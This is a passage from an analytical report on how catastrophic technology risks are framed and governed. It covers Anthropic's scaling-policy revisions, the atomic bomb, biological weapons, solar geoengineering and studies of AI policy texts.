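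Their history somewhat overstates how cautious governments were during the Cold War. Starr's limits were for civilian power stations, and governments accepted much greater danger from the weapons themselves. Engineers can also estimate how often a reactor's pumps and valves will fail, but nobody has a comparable method for assessing an AI model's aims. Still, these difficulties don't justify letting the developers choose the limit.

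Starr's upper limit also shows why ordinary thresholds are poorly suited to extinction risk. A hundred deaths a year per million people is a yearly risk of one in 10,000 for each person. With eight billion people alive, 800,000 scattered deaths a year would meet that limit, and so would a one in 10,000 yearly chance that everybody dies at once. Safety engineers therefore set separate limits for single events with many victims, and catastrophic AI risk would need one too.

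Thresholds can weaken even when there is no military rival. Boeing was competing with a new Airbus model when it developed the 737 MAX, and the US regulator had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own staff. The paperwork continued throughout, which made the weakness hard to see from outside. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Other countries' regulators provided a second check. After the second crash, China grounded the plane two days before the United States did.

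### What AI companies promised

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published the first safety framework for advanced AI in September 2023. Its rules required safeguards once a model had certain dangerous abilities. If a model could help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would need to filter its output more strictly and better protect its weights from theft. If the safeguards were not ready in time, the company would pause. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, which also became a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

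This is close to the path that medicines and aviation followed, except that the companies wrote the rules for themselves. The approach had some success. Anthropic (2026) says its framework pushed it to develop filters for chemical and biological weapons content, and it put the stricter safeguards into force in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published broadly similar frameworks within months of the first one, so at least some rivals were willing to copy a rule that involved no accusation against anyone.

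On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the framework with a new version that dropped the commitment to pause. It said this was partly because the framework's triggers had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question, but the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are available by the time such studies finish, so the Collingridge dilemma arises within months.

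The rest of the explanation concerned other people's behavior. Governments had turned toward competitiveness and growth, and one company might be unable to provide the safeguards for more capable models. Anthropic cited a report by the research organization RAND that judged security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds that if careful developers paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

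The old rules had also given the company a reason not to notice danger, because declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could force the company to pay for very expensive safeguards or to stop. One threshold covered models that could do all the work of a junior researcher at Anthropic. On February 10, Anthropic (2026) said that its newest model had not crossed this threshold, but that a crossing was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, the new policy replaced the threshold with a higher one, a model able to compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, and it has not removed any safeguard already in place. Still, Khlaaf and Myers West warn about developers moving a limit just as their products approach it, and this is a case of that, whatever Anthropic's motives.

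Anthropic has replaced the pause with safety goals that it does not treat as binding and a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models. The February version also promised delay if Anthropic had a clear lead over every competitor, or if there was strong evidence that all the leading competitors had dangerous models well under control. It promised no delay when several companies were close together and some were careless, the situation in which the models of racing in the previous section predict the least safety. If every company set the same conditions and none could check the others' safeguards, all of them would continue.

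Critics objected most to how Anthropic had presented the old promise. Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the new version, wrote the post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. A commenter on it recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, and argued that people who can change a commitment at any time haven't committed to anything. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz (2026) asked why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic could not.

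Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replied that the company had always been able to revise the policy, which had included an exception for cases where competitors did not follow similar rules. But he accepted that people could easily have taken it for a binding promise. In the discussion he said he had expected such frameworks to work mainly by leading to regulation, and that political support for regulation had fallen well short of his hopes. Williams and Freund came to prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would not keep. But they also point out that a pause by a leading company would have been a believable warning because of what the company gave up, and that a report calling the risk too high will not have the same effect while the company carries on.

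Anthropic has revised the policy four times since then, most recently in July (Anthropic, 2026). The April revision stated that the company remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate. It used that freedom in November, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, although no incident had forced it to. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes his view that the delay is "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

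The delay is real but limited restraint, because the company chose its length and can end it. Amodei also asked for rules that would bind everyone. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he wants to block models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. He suggested that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic will try a 14-day wait and that Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it doesn't support the idea that investors always punish caution. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI also called for guardrails.

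### Should a danger to everyone be routine?

All these measures assume that development continues under supervision, which some people reject. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) argues against building artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, and for building other kinds of AI instead. On this view, routine regulation is the wrong response to a technology that could cause human extinction. Congress could improve its medicines laws after the deaths of 1937, but nobody would be left to revise the rules after extinction. A regulator that tolerates a small risk of extinction every year would also only be postponing it.

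Amodei takes the opposite position in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and that stopping is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first. His argument for lasting precaution therefore depends partly on a claim about national rivals, which limits how much delay he can accept. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) answers that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown.

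However, a pause is not automatically safer. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, an earlier essay, says that a long global pause would reduce the danger considerably if governments enforced it and also restricted computer hardware. It describes the effects of a pause in the West alone as harder to judge if factories keep producing new hardware, because developers could use the accumulated chips to advance very quickly when the pause ended.

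The best reply to the objection is that emergencies end before long-horizon dangers do. Farrand's *Promising security, delivering dependency* describes a similar mismatch in the European Union's semiconductor policy. The EU successfully presented access to chips as an existential matter, but building up production takes many years, which did not fit the urgency of that claim. Training inspectors and developing reliable tests for AI would also take years, and the work would have to continue through changes of government and long periods when nothing went wrong.

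Even a complete ban would need this kind of routine work. Somebody would still have to count chips, visit data centers and pay the inspectors thirty years later, when few voters remembered why the ban existed. The extremely strict rules on smallpox virus already depend on routine inspections. Two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, hold the last known stocks, and World Health Organization teams inspect them every two years.

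The objection is therefore persuasive against a generous threshold but much less so against permanent rules in general. Routine policymaking rarely creates the political will to set a strict threshold. The American medicines laws of 1938 and 1962 both followed scandals, and a technology that has not yet killed anyone has not caused one. Legislators may need to feel some alarm before they will forbid something profitable. If they write the rules without that alarm, a permanent agency could keep a weak limit in force for decades, because companies will have designed their products to meet it.

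## Historical tests: atomic energy, biological weapons and solar geoengineering

In the early 1940s, American officials came to see the atomic bomb as a matter of national survival and built it as fast as they could. But this view may not have caused the program. Officials sometimes describe a danger in alarming terms to defend a decision they have already made. A war or a long rivalry can also lead them both to describe the danger that way and to build the weapon.

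### Cause, effect and shared causes

A shared cause can make a framing seem to influence decisions when it doesn't. Suppose governments make 100 decisions about dangerous technologies, half of them while facing a hostile rival. Governments with a rival build the technology 80 percent of the time and those without one 20 percent of the time, whatever their officials say about it. Officials present the technology as a national security matter in 40 of the 50 cases with a rival and in 10 of the 50 without. There will then be 34 programs among the 50 cases framed as security matters and 16 among the other 50. The framing seems to more than double the chance of a program, although in this example it has no effect.

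Dates and private records help separate the explanations. If a framing caused a program, someone with the power to approve the program should have heard the framing and then changed course. If officials chose the framing to defend a decision, their private papers should show that the decision came before the speeches. Rivalry is harder to rule out. The best evidence would come from cases where the rivalry stayed the same while the framing changed, or where one government treated two technologies differently during the same rivalry.

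Walker (2020), in *On Nuclear Embeddedness and (Ir)Reversibility*, gives a reason to expect that the framing often follows the development of the weapons. He finds that governments always craft a story to justify their nuclear weapons as they move from development to deployment. The story usually names a threatening rival and often draws on national history, as in the French claim that the country's nuclear force guarantees France will never be invaded again. Anyone who challenges such beliefs risks losing a say in nuclear policy. Once a country has nuclear weapons, its speeches will therefore be full of national-security language, whatever its reasons were for building them.

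It is also hard to measure which framing made people safer. No nuclear war has happened since 1945, which the Global Governance Forum (2024) attributes to successful global governance, luck or both. Decades can pass without a catastrophe even when the yearly risk is serious, so survival so far is weak evidence for either framing. Governments' decisions about what to build, ban and hide are better evidence.

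### The fear of a German bomb

The atomic bomb meets the simplest test of timing, because people feared it before it existed. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret because of its military uses. In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered that uranium atoms could split, which made a chain reaction look possible in practice. Szilard asked other physicists to stop publishing on the subject. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused, and its articles of March and April 1939 showed that splitting uranium released enough neutrons to keep a reaction going. Ord (2022) recounts in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that on April 29 *The New York Times* described the possibility of huge explosions and German officials held a secret meeting about fission.

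That August, Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Franklin Roosevelt in a letter that Germany might build such a bomb. The warning was not enough to start a large program, and the work went to a poorly run committee with little money. The British, who were ahead on theory, sent a report arguing that a bomb was feasible, but the committee's head, Lyman Briggs, filed it without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British program, flew to the United States in 1941 to find out why nobody had answered. He took the British results directly to the physicist Ernest Lawrence, and both men lobbied for a much larger effort. Roosevelt approved an expansion that October, two months before the United States entered the war.

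The fear of Germany was present in both 1939 and 1941, so it can't explain what changed. By 1941 there was stronger evidence that a bomb would work and might be ready before the war ended. Fear still mattered, because it is hard to imagine Congress or the army paying for such an uncertain weapon in peacetime, and because fear persuaded many scientists to join who would otherwise have avoided weapons work.

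All five major powers that Ord examines tried to develop a bomb during the war. Japan's program grew to about 100 researchers. Germany started early but decided in 1942 against a full-scale effort. The Soviet Union gave its program a much lower priority in 1941, just as the German invasion put the state's survival in doubt, and had only about 20 scientists on it in 1943. A country being invaded has reason to put conventional weapons first. Fear for national survival therefore led to a crash program only where a government also had money to spare, good scientific advice and enough time.

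### A crash program that outlived its reason

Once Roosevelt committed to what became the Manhattan Project, spending rose quickly. The United States spent about $15 million in the first three years and $1.8 billion in the next three. At its peak, the project employed about one in every thousand Americans.

The project's managers set cost aside to save time. They pursued both possible bomb designs, one using uranium-235 and the other plutonium. Uranium-235 is chemically identical to ordinary uranium, so separating it was extremely laborious. Ord calculates that the separation took about 60 percent of the project's budget. Engineers didn't know which separation method would work, so they tried several at once. The uranium route cost about three times as much as the plutonium route and produced fewer bombs, but the first bombs of each kind were ready within three days of each other.

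Very few people had to approve the Manhattan Project. In early 1944 the War Department told a handful of congressional leaders about it so that they would let the money through without asking questions. Most of the members who voted for the funds didn't know what the money was for, and Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945. In securitization theory's terms, the enabling audience was a president and a few legislators. Public opinion could play no part because the public didn't know about the project.

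Secrecy also sustained the belief that Germany was close to building a bomb. Allied governments learned how little the German program had achieved only when a scientific intelligence team captured documents in Strasbourg in November 1944. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, soon after he heard that Germany had no significant bomb program. Nearly all his colleagues stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the first atomic test took place in July.

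This fits the claim that a project justified by national survival is hard to stop when the original threat disappears. But the United States was still fighting Japan, and many officials thought the bomb would end that war sooner. Some were also thinking about the Soviet Union. Rotblat recalled hearing General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say in 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. If his memory was accurate, at least one important official had replaced the German threat with a Soviet one before the German threat was gone. The case shows that a crash program can continue after its stated reason is gone, but not how much of that was due to the framing rather than to the ongoing war or to any organization's reluctance to abandon a $2 billion project just before it succeeds.

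### Appeals on humanity's behalf

Several scientists began to argue during the war that the bomb endangered everyone. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Roosevelt in August 1944 and proposed telling the Soviet Union about the project before the bomb was ready, to help prevent an arms race. Roosevelt and Winston Churchill rejected the idea a few weeks later and agreed to make sure Bohr leaked nothing to the Russians. In June 1945 a committee in Chicago under James Franck advised against a surprise atomic attack on Japan, because it would destroy the trust needed for international control of atomic weapons later. Szilard collected 70 signatures on a petition to Truman the next month, but the army held it and Truman did not see it before the bombing.

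These scientists could reach the president only through the institution they wanted to restrain, so it is hard to know whether their argument was unpersuasive or went unheard.

After Hiroshima, scientists who favoured international control of atomic energy could speak in public, and for a while the idea had official support. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces the attempts of scientists, officials and other specialists from 1944 to 1951 to prevent an arms race while sharing the benefits of atomic energy. The most ambitious American proposal was the Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946. Robert Oppenheimer, the former Los Alamos director, and his co-authors thought that inspectors could not reliably police national nuclear industries, because the same plant could make fuel for a reactor or a bomb. They wanted an international authority to control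 uranium mines and run all the dangerous plants itself. Any country that built its own enrichment plant would then be breaking the rules, whatever its stated purpose, and other countries would have time to respond.

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present a version of the plan to the United Nations. On June 14, 1946, Baruch opened by telling the delegates they faced "a choice between the quick and the dead", words that Lewis-Jones also quotes. He spoke in humanity's name, but he had changed the proposal in ways that favored the United States. Under his version, no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation, and the United States would keep its bombs until the system of control was working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries ban the weapons and destroy those they had before setting up a system of control. Two weeks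 after Baruch's speech, the United States tested an atomic bomb at Bikini Atoll. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American approach in December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent.

Sears's explanation, that national fears defeated an appeal for humanity, fits these events. But Joseph Stalin had ordered his own crash program in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, and there is little sign that he ever seriously considered international control. A more generous American offer might not have changed his mind. The historians Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko, whose book the Rising Powers Initiative summarizes, argue that Truman was at first willing to consider cooperation but then found that it would ruin him politically, especially once the public learned about Soviet atomic spies.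 They also stress that a country that secretly kept a few bombs could dominate others that had given theirs up, so partial measures would have protected nobody, and neither government would accept total ones.

The failure of the Baruch plan is weak evidence about the power of framing, because rivalry, the spy scandal and the difficulty of verification would have hindered agreement even if both leaders had considered the bomb a threat to everyone. It is stronger evidence that a government can give humanity's survival as the official reason for a proposal whose terms protect its own nation's advantage.

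The bomb took on a larger role in American policy over the next few years. In July 1948, during the Berlin crisis, Truman sent B-29 bombers to Europe to signal that the United States would defend its allies with nuclear weapons, although these planes had not been modified to carry them.

### Giving up biological weapons

On November 25, 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its research to defense. The Cold War was still going on, and the Soviet Union had promised nothing in return. This decision contradicts the theory that great-power rivalry always prevents restraint.

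Nixon's public statement mixed both referent objects. He said that the weapons could cause global epidemics and that mankind already carried "too many of the seeds of its own destruction". The arguments inside the government were mainly about national advantage. The United States could already deter an attack with nuclear weapons, so germ weapons added little. They were also cheap, so if American scientists perfected them, poorer countries could copy the results and threaten the United States in ways they otherwise could not. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who knew Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger, made this case for years. Public anger over the deaths of thousands of sheep near an army chemical testing ground in Utah in 1968 also helped.

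The United States gave up little by stopping, so this is weaker evidence of restraint than a ban on nuclear weapons would have been. Cross and Carus (2025) observe that armies have used biological weapons only a few times, which suggests limited military value, and that the weapons provoke unusual disgust. Both facts made the weapons easier to give up, whatever words officials used. American field trials in the 1960s had suggested, however, that germs could infect people over very large areas, so the government was not giving up a useless weapon. In terms of the racing model, enmity toward the Soviet Union was high, but losing this particular race would not have hurt the United States much.

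One reason for stopping, Nixon's worry that germs would spread beyond their target, could also weaken. According to the Hoover Institution's *Biosecurity Really* (2025), genetic differences might one day allow an attacker to infect one group of people and spare another. That would remove Nixon's objection, and a ban based on a calculation of national advantage is no longer safe if the calculation changes.

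The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. Its members promised "for the sake of all mankind" never to develop or stockpile biological weapons, but the convention had no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed and then secretly enlarged its program, much of it under Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes founded soon after the convention. The program eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Belfield's tribute, *Nathan Sears*, cites a judgment that it was the only biological weapons program to come close to nuclear weapons in its capacity to kill. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992.

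Former Soviet officials later said they had assumed that the Americans were cheating too. Both governments were asking in the same years whether biological weapons would protect their own country from the other. The United States concluded that it was safer without them, while the Soviet Union built more of them than any country ever had. The two governments differed in what they believed about the weapons and about each other. A national-security framing does not settle either question, and no inspector was able to correct the Soviet belief that the Americans were cheating.

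### The growth of American biodefense

The convention permits work on germs for protective purposes, and in the United States this work grew greatly after 2001. A week after the September 11 attacks, somebody began mailing letters containing anthrax to journalists and senators. Five people died and 17 fell ill. Biological danger soon moved up the security agenda. *Biosecurity Reconsidered* (2021) recounts that in 2004 a UN panel called for more effort against both infectious disease and biological terrorism. Two years later, the US National Security Strategy put pandemic disease in the same category as terrorists acquiring nuclear, biological or chemical weapons.

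American spending on civilian biodefense rose from well under $1 billion in 2001 to about $4 billion the next year, and exceeded that for much of the following decade. In 2004 Congress set aside $5.6 billion over ten years for Project BioShield, through which the government buys vaccines and drugs that have no commercial market.

The number of laboratories handling dangerous germs also grew. Biosafety level 4, the strictest level of containment, is for agents such as Ebola that have often had no vaccine or treatment. According to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, the country had five level 4 laboratories before the attacks and 15 by 2007, including at least one still being planned. Level 3 laboratories handle germs that can cause serious disease when inhaled. The number of these laboratories registered to work with the most dangerous agents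 rose from 415 in 2004 to 1,362 in 2008. The auditors also found that no single agency was responsible for knowing how many high-containment laboratories existed or for judging their combined risk.

More laboratories mean more people who could make a mistake or steal a germ. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the army's biodefense institute, sent the anthrax letters. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. A National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the attack that did most to justify expanding the biodefense program came from inside it.

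The attacks also do not fully explain the policy, because some of the preference for secrecy came before them, although most of the money came after. In July 2001, two months before the attacks, the United States rejected a draft agreement to add inspections to the convention, partly to protect its biodefense work and companies' secrets. On September 4, *The New York Times* revealed secret American projects that included building a copy of a Soviet germ bomb for testing.

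A program that expands laboratories and secrecy can still save lives, and some of the spending did make people safer. The government paid to develop a smallpox vaccine with milder side effects in case terrorists used the virus, and health workers gave it to people at risk during the 2022 mpox outbreak.

Nixon and the officials of the 2000s all presented germs as a danger to the nation, but Nixon closed a weapons program and the later officials built laboratories. In 1969 the danger lay partly in what others would learn from the American program, so ending it was a way to protect the country. In 2001 officials imagined a terrorist who could not be deterred, and vaccine research required handling the same germs. The response depended more on how officials thought the harm would reach the country than on whether they called it a national security problem.

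### Solar geoengineering before anyone has used it

Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space, for instance by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, but it would not remove greenhouse gases. No government has used it on a large scale. This makes it useful for studying framing, because officials have no existing program to defend and so can't be describing the danger to justify one.

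Climate modelers often assume that a single planner would run solar geoengineering for the good of the whole planet. To find out how national security professionals see it, Olaf Corry, Duncan McLaren and Nikolaj Kornbech interviewed 19 of them from the United States, Canada, Britain, Denmark, Russia and NATO. Many knew little about the subject. The researchers gave each of them a short description from a National Academies report and asked what they would need to know to judge the technology's implications for security. They also drew on notes from eight workshops, and published the results in 2024.

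The security experts paid less attention to temperature than to power and distrust. Better scientific control of the technology did not reassure them, because they thought a country able to steer its neighbors' weather could blackmail them, while one without that control would still be blamed for droughts and floods. One interviewee recalled Russian rumors in 2010 that an American climate weapon had caused that summer's heat waves and forest fires. Without prompting, many brought up counter-geoengineering, meaning efforts to cancel another country's cooling. Some also pointed out that temperatures would jump if a cooling program that was hiding a lot of warming stopped suddenly, so a hostile state could gain powerful leverage by threatening to sabotage it.

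The interviewees' suspicions followed existing rivalries. Those speaking from a Russian perspective thought the United States was the most likely to act alone, and pointed to its Cold War weather experiments, while others suspected Russia. This is the clearest sign of a shared cause in any of these cases, because the technology was new to many of the interviewees, yet they applied their existing distrust to it within about an hour.

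Most of the same experts wanted international rules, starting with research, and several suggested nuclear arms control as a model. One thought that research regulation had to be in place before any country invested heavily, because it would be impossible to set up afterwards. But the experts doubted that governments would agree, and expected a research race in which countries deterred one another with threats. Another said that in war games scientists turn to geoengineering early, while military players avoid it until climate damage has become a severe security problem. Such military caution could delay deployment for years and then end abruptly in an emergency.

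The study has clear limits. The researchers found their interviewees through contacts in Arctic security, and none came from China or a developing country. The researchers also supplied the description and sometimes raised topics such as controllability, which may have encouraged particular worries. The interviewees were predicting what governments would do, and such predictions are often wrong.

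Some people who study the security risks of solar geoengineering disagree with the alarm. In 2025 several British news stories described a scenario in which Vladimir Putin attacks Britain with a targeted injection of particles. Sikorsky (2025), in *A Dose of Realism*, replied that such an attack is currently unlikely for scientific and technical reasons, and that talking about it distracts from more realistic tensions. One contributor to SRM360's *Should SRM Be Seen as a Security Issue?* argues that a dispute over geoengineering could worsen relations between the United States and China and even contribute to a war. But he does not call geoengineering a serious security issue in itself, because the danger would be indirect, unlike the immediate dangers AI could pose.

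Governments have already banned a related practice, the hostile use of techniques for changing the environment. The superpowers negotiated the convention, which opened for signature in 1977, after American planes seeded clouds over Southeast Asia to flood enemy supply routes. It allows peaceful uses, so a country that sprayed particles to cool the planet could claim to be obeying it. As with biological weapons, governments gave up little by agreeing to the ban, because cloud seeding had never been a very effective weapon.

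### Sears's ten cases

Sears looked beyond his detailed case studies to ten attempts to persuade the great powers that something threatened all humanity. He counted four as at least partial successes.

| Attempt | Outcome | What complicates it |
|---|---|---|
| International control of atomic energy | Failure | Stalin had started his own program first |
| Nuclear proliferation | Success, at least partial | The treaty also protects the existing nuclear powers |
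| Biological weapons | Success, at least partial | The Soviet Union secretly expanded its program |
| Ozone hole | Success, at least partial | Industry could develop substitutes |
| Nuclear winter | Success, at least partial | The Cold War was ending as arsenals began to shrink |
| Global warming | Failure | Fossil fuels support whole economies |
| Prohibition of nuclear weapons | Failure | No nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 treaty |
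| Artificial intelligence | Failure | The case was still open when Sears finished |
| Climate emergency | Failure | It overlaps with global warming |
| Biodiversity loss | Failure | It has many causes and no single technology to ban |

The coding of biological weapons is less clear than it looks in the table. Sears's abstract, reproduced on the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, describes his three detailed studies, including one of the Biological Weapons Convention, as cases of "macrosecuritization (failure)". Read literally, this makes the convention a failure. But the parentheses may mean that he was studying both macrosecuritization and its failure, since he says in the abstract that he wants to explain both. *Nathan Sears* supports the second reading, because Belfield lists biological weapons among the issues on which the great powers agreed. Sears was most likely coding agreement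 on the threat in 1972, in which case the Soviet program counts against the treaty's effect rather than against the agreement.

Other scholars would fill in the table differently. Uchaev and Kvartalnov see no success on nuclear weapons, so they would mark two of his successes as failures. The disagreement is partly about how much has to change before an attempt counts as a success.

With ten cases, small changes of this kind matter a great deal. Suppose the humanity framing won in all four successes and the national framing won in all six failures. If framing and outcome were unrelated, the chance of this match would be 1 in 210, which looks like strong support for Sears. But if a researcher decides, from the evidence about 1969, that national advantage was behind the agreement on biological weapons, three humanity framings remain, and the chance that all three would fall among the successes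 is 1 in 30. If the superpowers also backed the non-proliferation treaty mainly to keep other countries from getting the bomb, only two remain and the chance rises to 2 in 15, which few researchers would find convincing as evidence.

Even these odds are too generous, because the cases aren't independent. Four of the ten concern nuclear weapons, two concern the climate, and the same few governments decided all of them. The list also leaves out other agreements. Nathan Sears suggests adding the control of anti-ballistic missiles, which the United States and the Soviet Union limited by treaty in 1972. Each side feared that good defenses would tempt the other to strike first, so both accepted a limit on a technology that was supposed to protect them. The list also omits technologies that nobody described as a threat to humanity, including any that scientists or regulators quietly restrained.

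A few cases can still disprove a rule that claims to have no exceptions. The 1969 renunciation shows that national-security reasoning does not always lead to more weapons, and the Soviet program shows that a treaty made for all mankind does not always restrain its signatories. But the cases cannot establish rates, such as how often a national framing ends in a crash program. Ord is similarly careful about applying the history of the bomb to AI. He compares that history to another traveler's account of a nearby land, and noted in 2022 that the world was not on the brink of total war and that companies, rather than competing national programs, might do much of the work on AI.

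## How AI danger has been framed and how audiences respond

Much of the argument about AI takes place in public documents, so researchers can study it while governments are still deciding what to do. Historians had to wait for declassified papers to learn how officials talked about the atomic bomb.

### Threat and risk in American texts

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells took their 25 American texts from government bodies, scientific and technical organizations, and two news outlets, CNN and *The New York Times*. They labeled passages in each text using a list of 30 codes that included "risk", "adversary" and "regulation". A code's share of all the labels in a document shows roughly how much of the document concerns that subject.

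By this measure, the 2019 report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence emphasized militarization more and regulation less than President Biden's 2023 executive order did. "Militarization" made up 10.67 percent of the codings in the report and 1.60 percent in the order, while "regulation" made up 3.34 percent and 20.32 percent, respectively. The commission also mentioned China 696 times.

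Across all 25 texts, "regulation" occurred together with "risk" 66 times and with "threat" 7 times. These counts exaggerate the contrast, because the researchers used the "risk" code about three times as often as the "threat" code (1,135 times against 383). As a share of each code's total, the figures are 5.8 and 1.8 percent. For "militarization", the shares are similar for "risk" (2.4 percent) and "threat" (2.9 percent), but higher for "adversary" (7.1 percent). Military language in these texts therefore seems to be associated more with the presence of an enemy than with the word "threat".

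Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells attribute the pattern mainly to the type of institution. Defense bodies exist to watch for adversaries, while regulatory agencies already have procedures they can apply to a new hazard. They say the administration may matter too, since most of the threat texts date from Donald Trump's first term and most of the risk texts from Biden's. But they call this explanation inconclusive, partly because Trump's 2020 order on federal agencies' use of AI treated security mostly in terms of indirect risks.

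Comparing the commission's report with Biden's order can't separate these explanations, because the two documents differ in author, president and date, and ChatGPT came out between them. An executive order also instructs agencies, so it will naturally contain more about rules than an advisory report on defense. A code count can show what a document is about, but not whether its writer wants an arms buildup. "Militarization" made up 43.7 percent of the codings in a 2020 report on AI and national security by the Congressional Research Service, four times the commission's figure, although the service briefs Congress without recommending policies.

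The counts also don't show that risk framing produces regulation. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells treated references to regulation as one of the signs of a risk framing, so the two were bound to appear together. They don't report how often separate coders agreed on a label.

They nevertheless conclude that governments should prefer risk framing to threat framing, because risk framing suits long-term oversight and international cooperation, and should eventually handle AI through ordinary politics. They base this preference on securitization theory, since they did not trace what any of the 25 texts led to. They say a duty to report training runs and test results needs no securitization, as drug companies and airlines already meet similar demands. But they concede that a system in which the government registers, monitors and controls every model above a certain capability probably would need it.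 People who fear extinction often want something closer to that system.

### "Safety" in Brussels, Washington and Beijing

In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) compared governments by mapping the vocabulary of official AI texts from the European Union, the United States and China between 2023 and 2025. They moved a 15-word window through the texts, recorded which terms appeared in it together, and scored each pair. A score of 0 means two terms appear together only as often as chance would predict, and 1 means they always appear together. For example, two terms that each appear in 10 percent of the windows would share 1 percent of them by chance. If they share 5 percent, their score is about 0.54.

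| | Most connected term | Closest neighbors of "safety" | Terms at the core of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | High risk | Health (0.52), security (0.32) | Conformity assessment, notified body |
| United States | Risk | Robustness (0.38), reliability (0.34) | Education, employment, finance |
| China | *Anquan* (safety or security) | Stability (0.24), evaluation (0.23) | Generated content, labeling |

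Guo and Zhang infer that the EU treats AI as a product to certify, the United States treats it as a system whose performance engineers should improve, and China treats it as infrastructure that the state must keep stable. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a Chinese official cannot distinguish accidents from attacks by choosing between two words, as an English speaker can.

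The American result is fragile because it rests on little data. "Robustness" appeared in only 15 windows, 14 of which also contained "safety". If the window moves one word at a time, a single use of a word falls inside 15 successive windows, so the strongest American association seems to come from one sentence. The European result rests on much more data, with "health" in 975 windows and "safety" in 715 of those. However, the EU's AI Act repeats "health, safety and fundamental rights" as a legal formula, which would raise the score regardless of its drafters' intentions.

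Guo and Zhang go further and argue that, because of these differences, technical adjustment cannot produce cross-border coordination. That seems too strong. The Soviet Union and the United States had very different ideas about what industry was for but still followed common aviation standards. Governments could agree to run a particular test on their models without agreeing on a definition of safety.

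In China, the audience for security claims includes those who have to carry out the policy. Zeng (2021), in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, argued that the central government presents AI as a security matter to mobilize local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. Old anxieties about technological weakness and the regime's security made this easier, as did tension with other great powers. Zeng warned that the approach could turn Chinese AI inward and damage the industry it was meant to build.

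According to Zeng's *ChatGPT as a security threat* (2025), ChatGPT's success made Chinese officials worry about the regime's ideological security as well as losing ground to the United States. The government responded with measures to regulate generative AI and preserve domestic stability. Threat framing can lead to binding rules when officials think the technology itself endangers what they want to protect. But rules about what a chatbot may tell its users would do little to stop a more capable system from escaping control.

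Chinese leaders also speak on humanity's behalf. Vuori quotes Xi Jinping as saying that no country can solve a global problem alone. Vuori regards such claims by states as bids for major-power status, which makes them weak evidence of what leaders privately fear.

### Two appeals by scientists

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells read the Center for AI Safety's 2023 extinction statement as a threat text, partly because it calls for urgent action. They read the statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety as risk texts because those statements aim to fit AI into governments' agendas without calling for extraordinary measures.

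In a statement from the Dialogues' Beijing meeting in March 2024, the scientists warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". They traced the danger to unsafe development, deployment and use, which people can change. They expected technical research and international governance to remove most of the risk while keeping the benefits.

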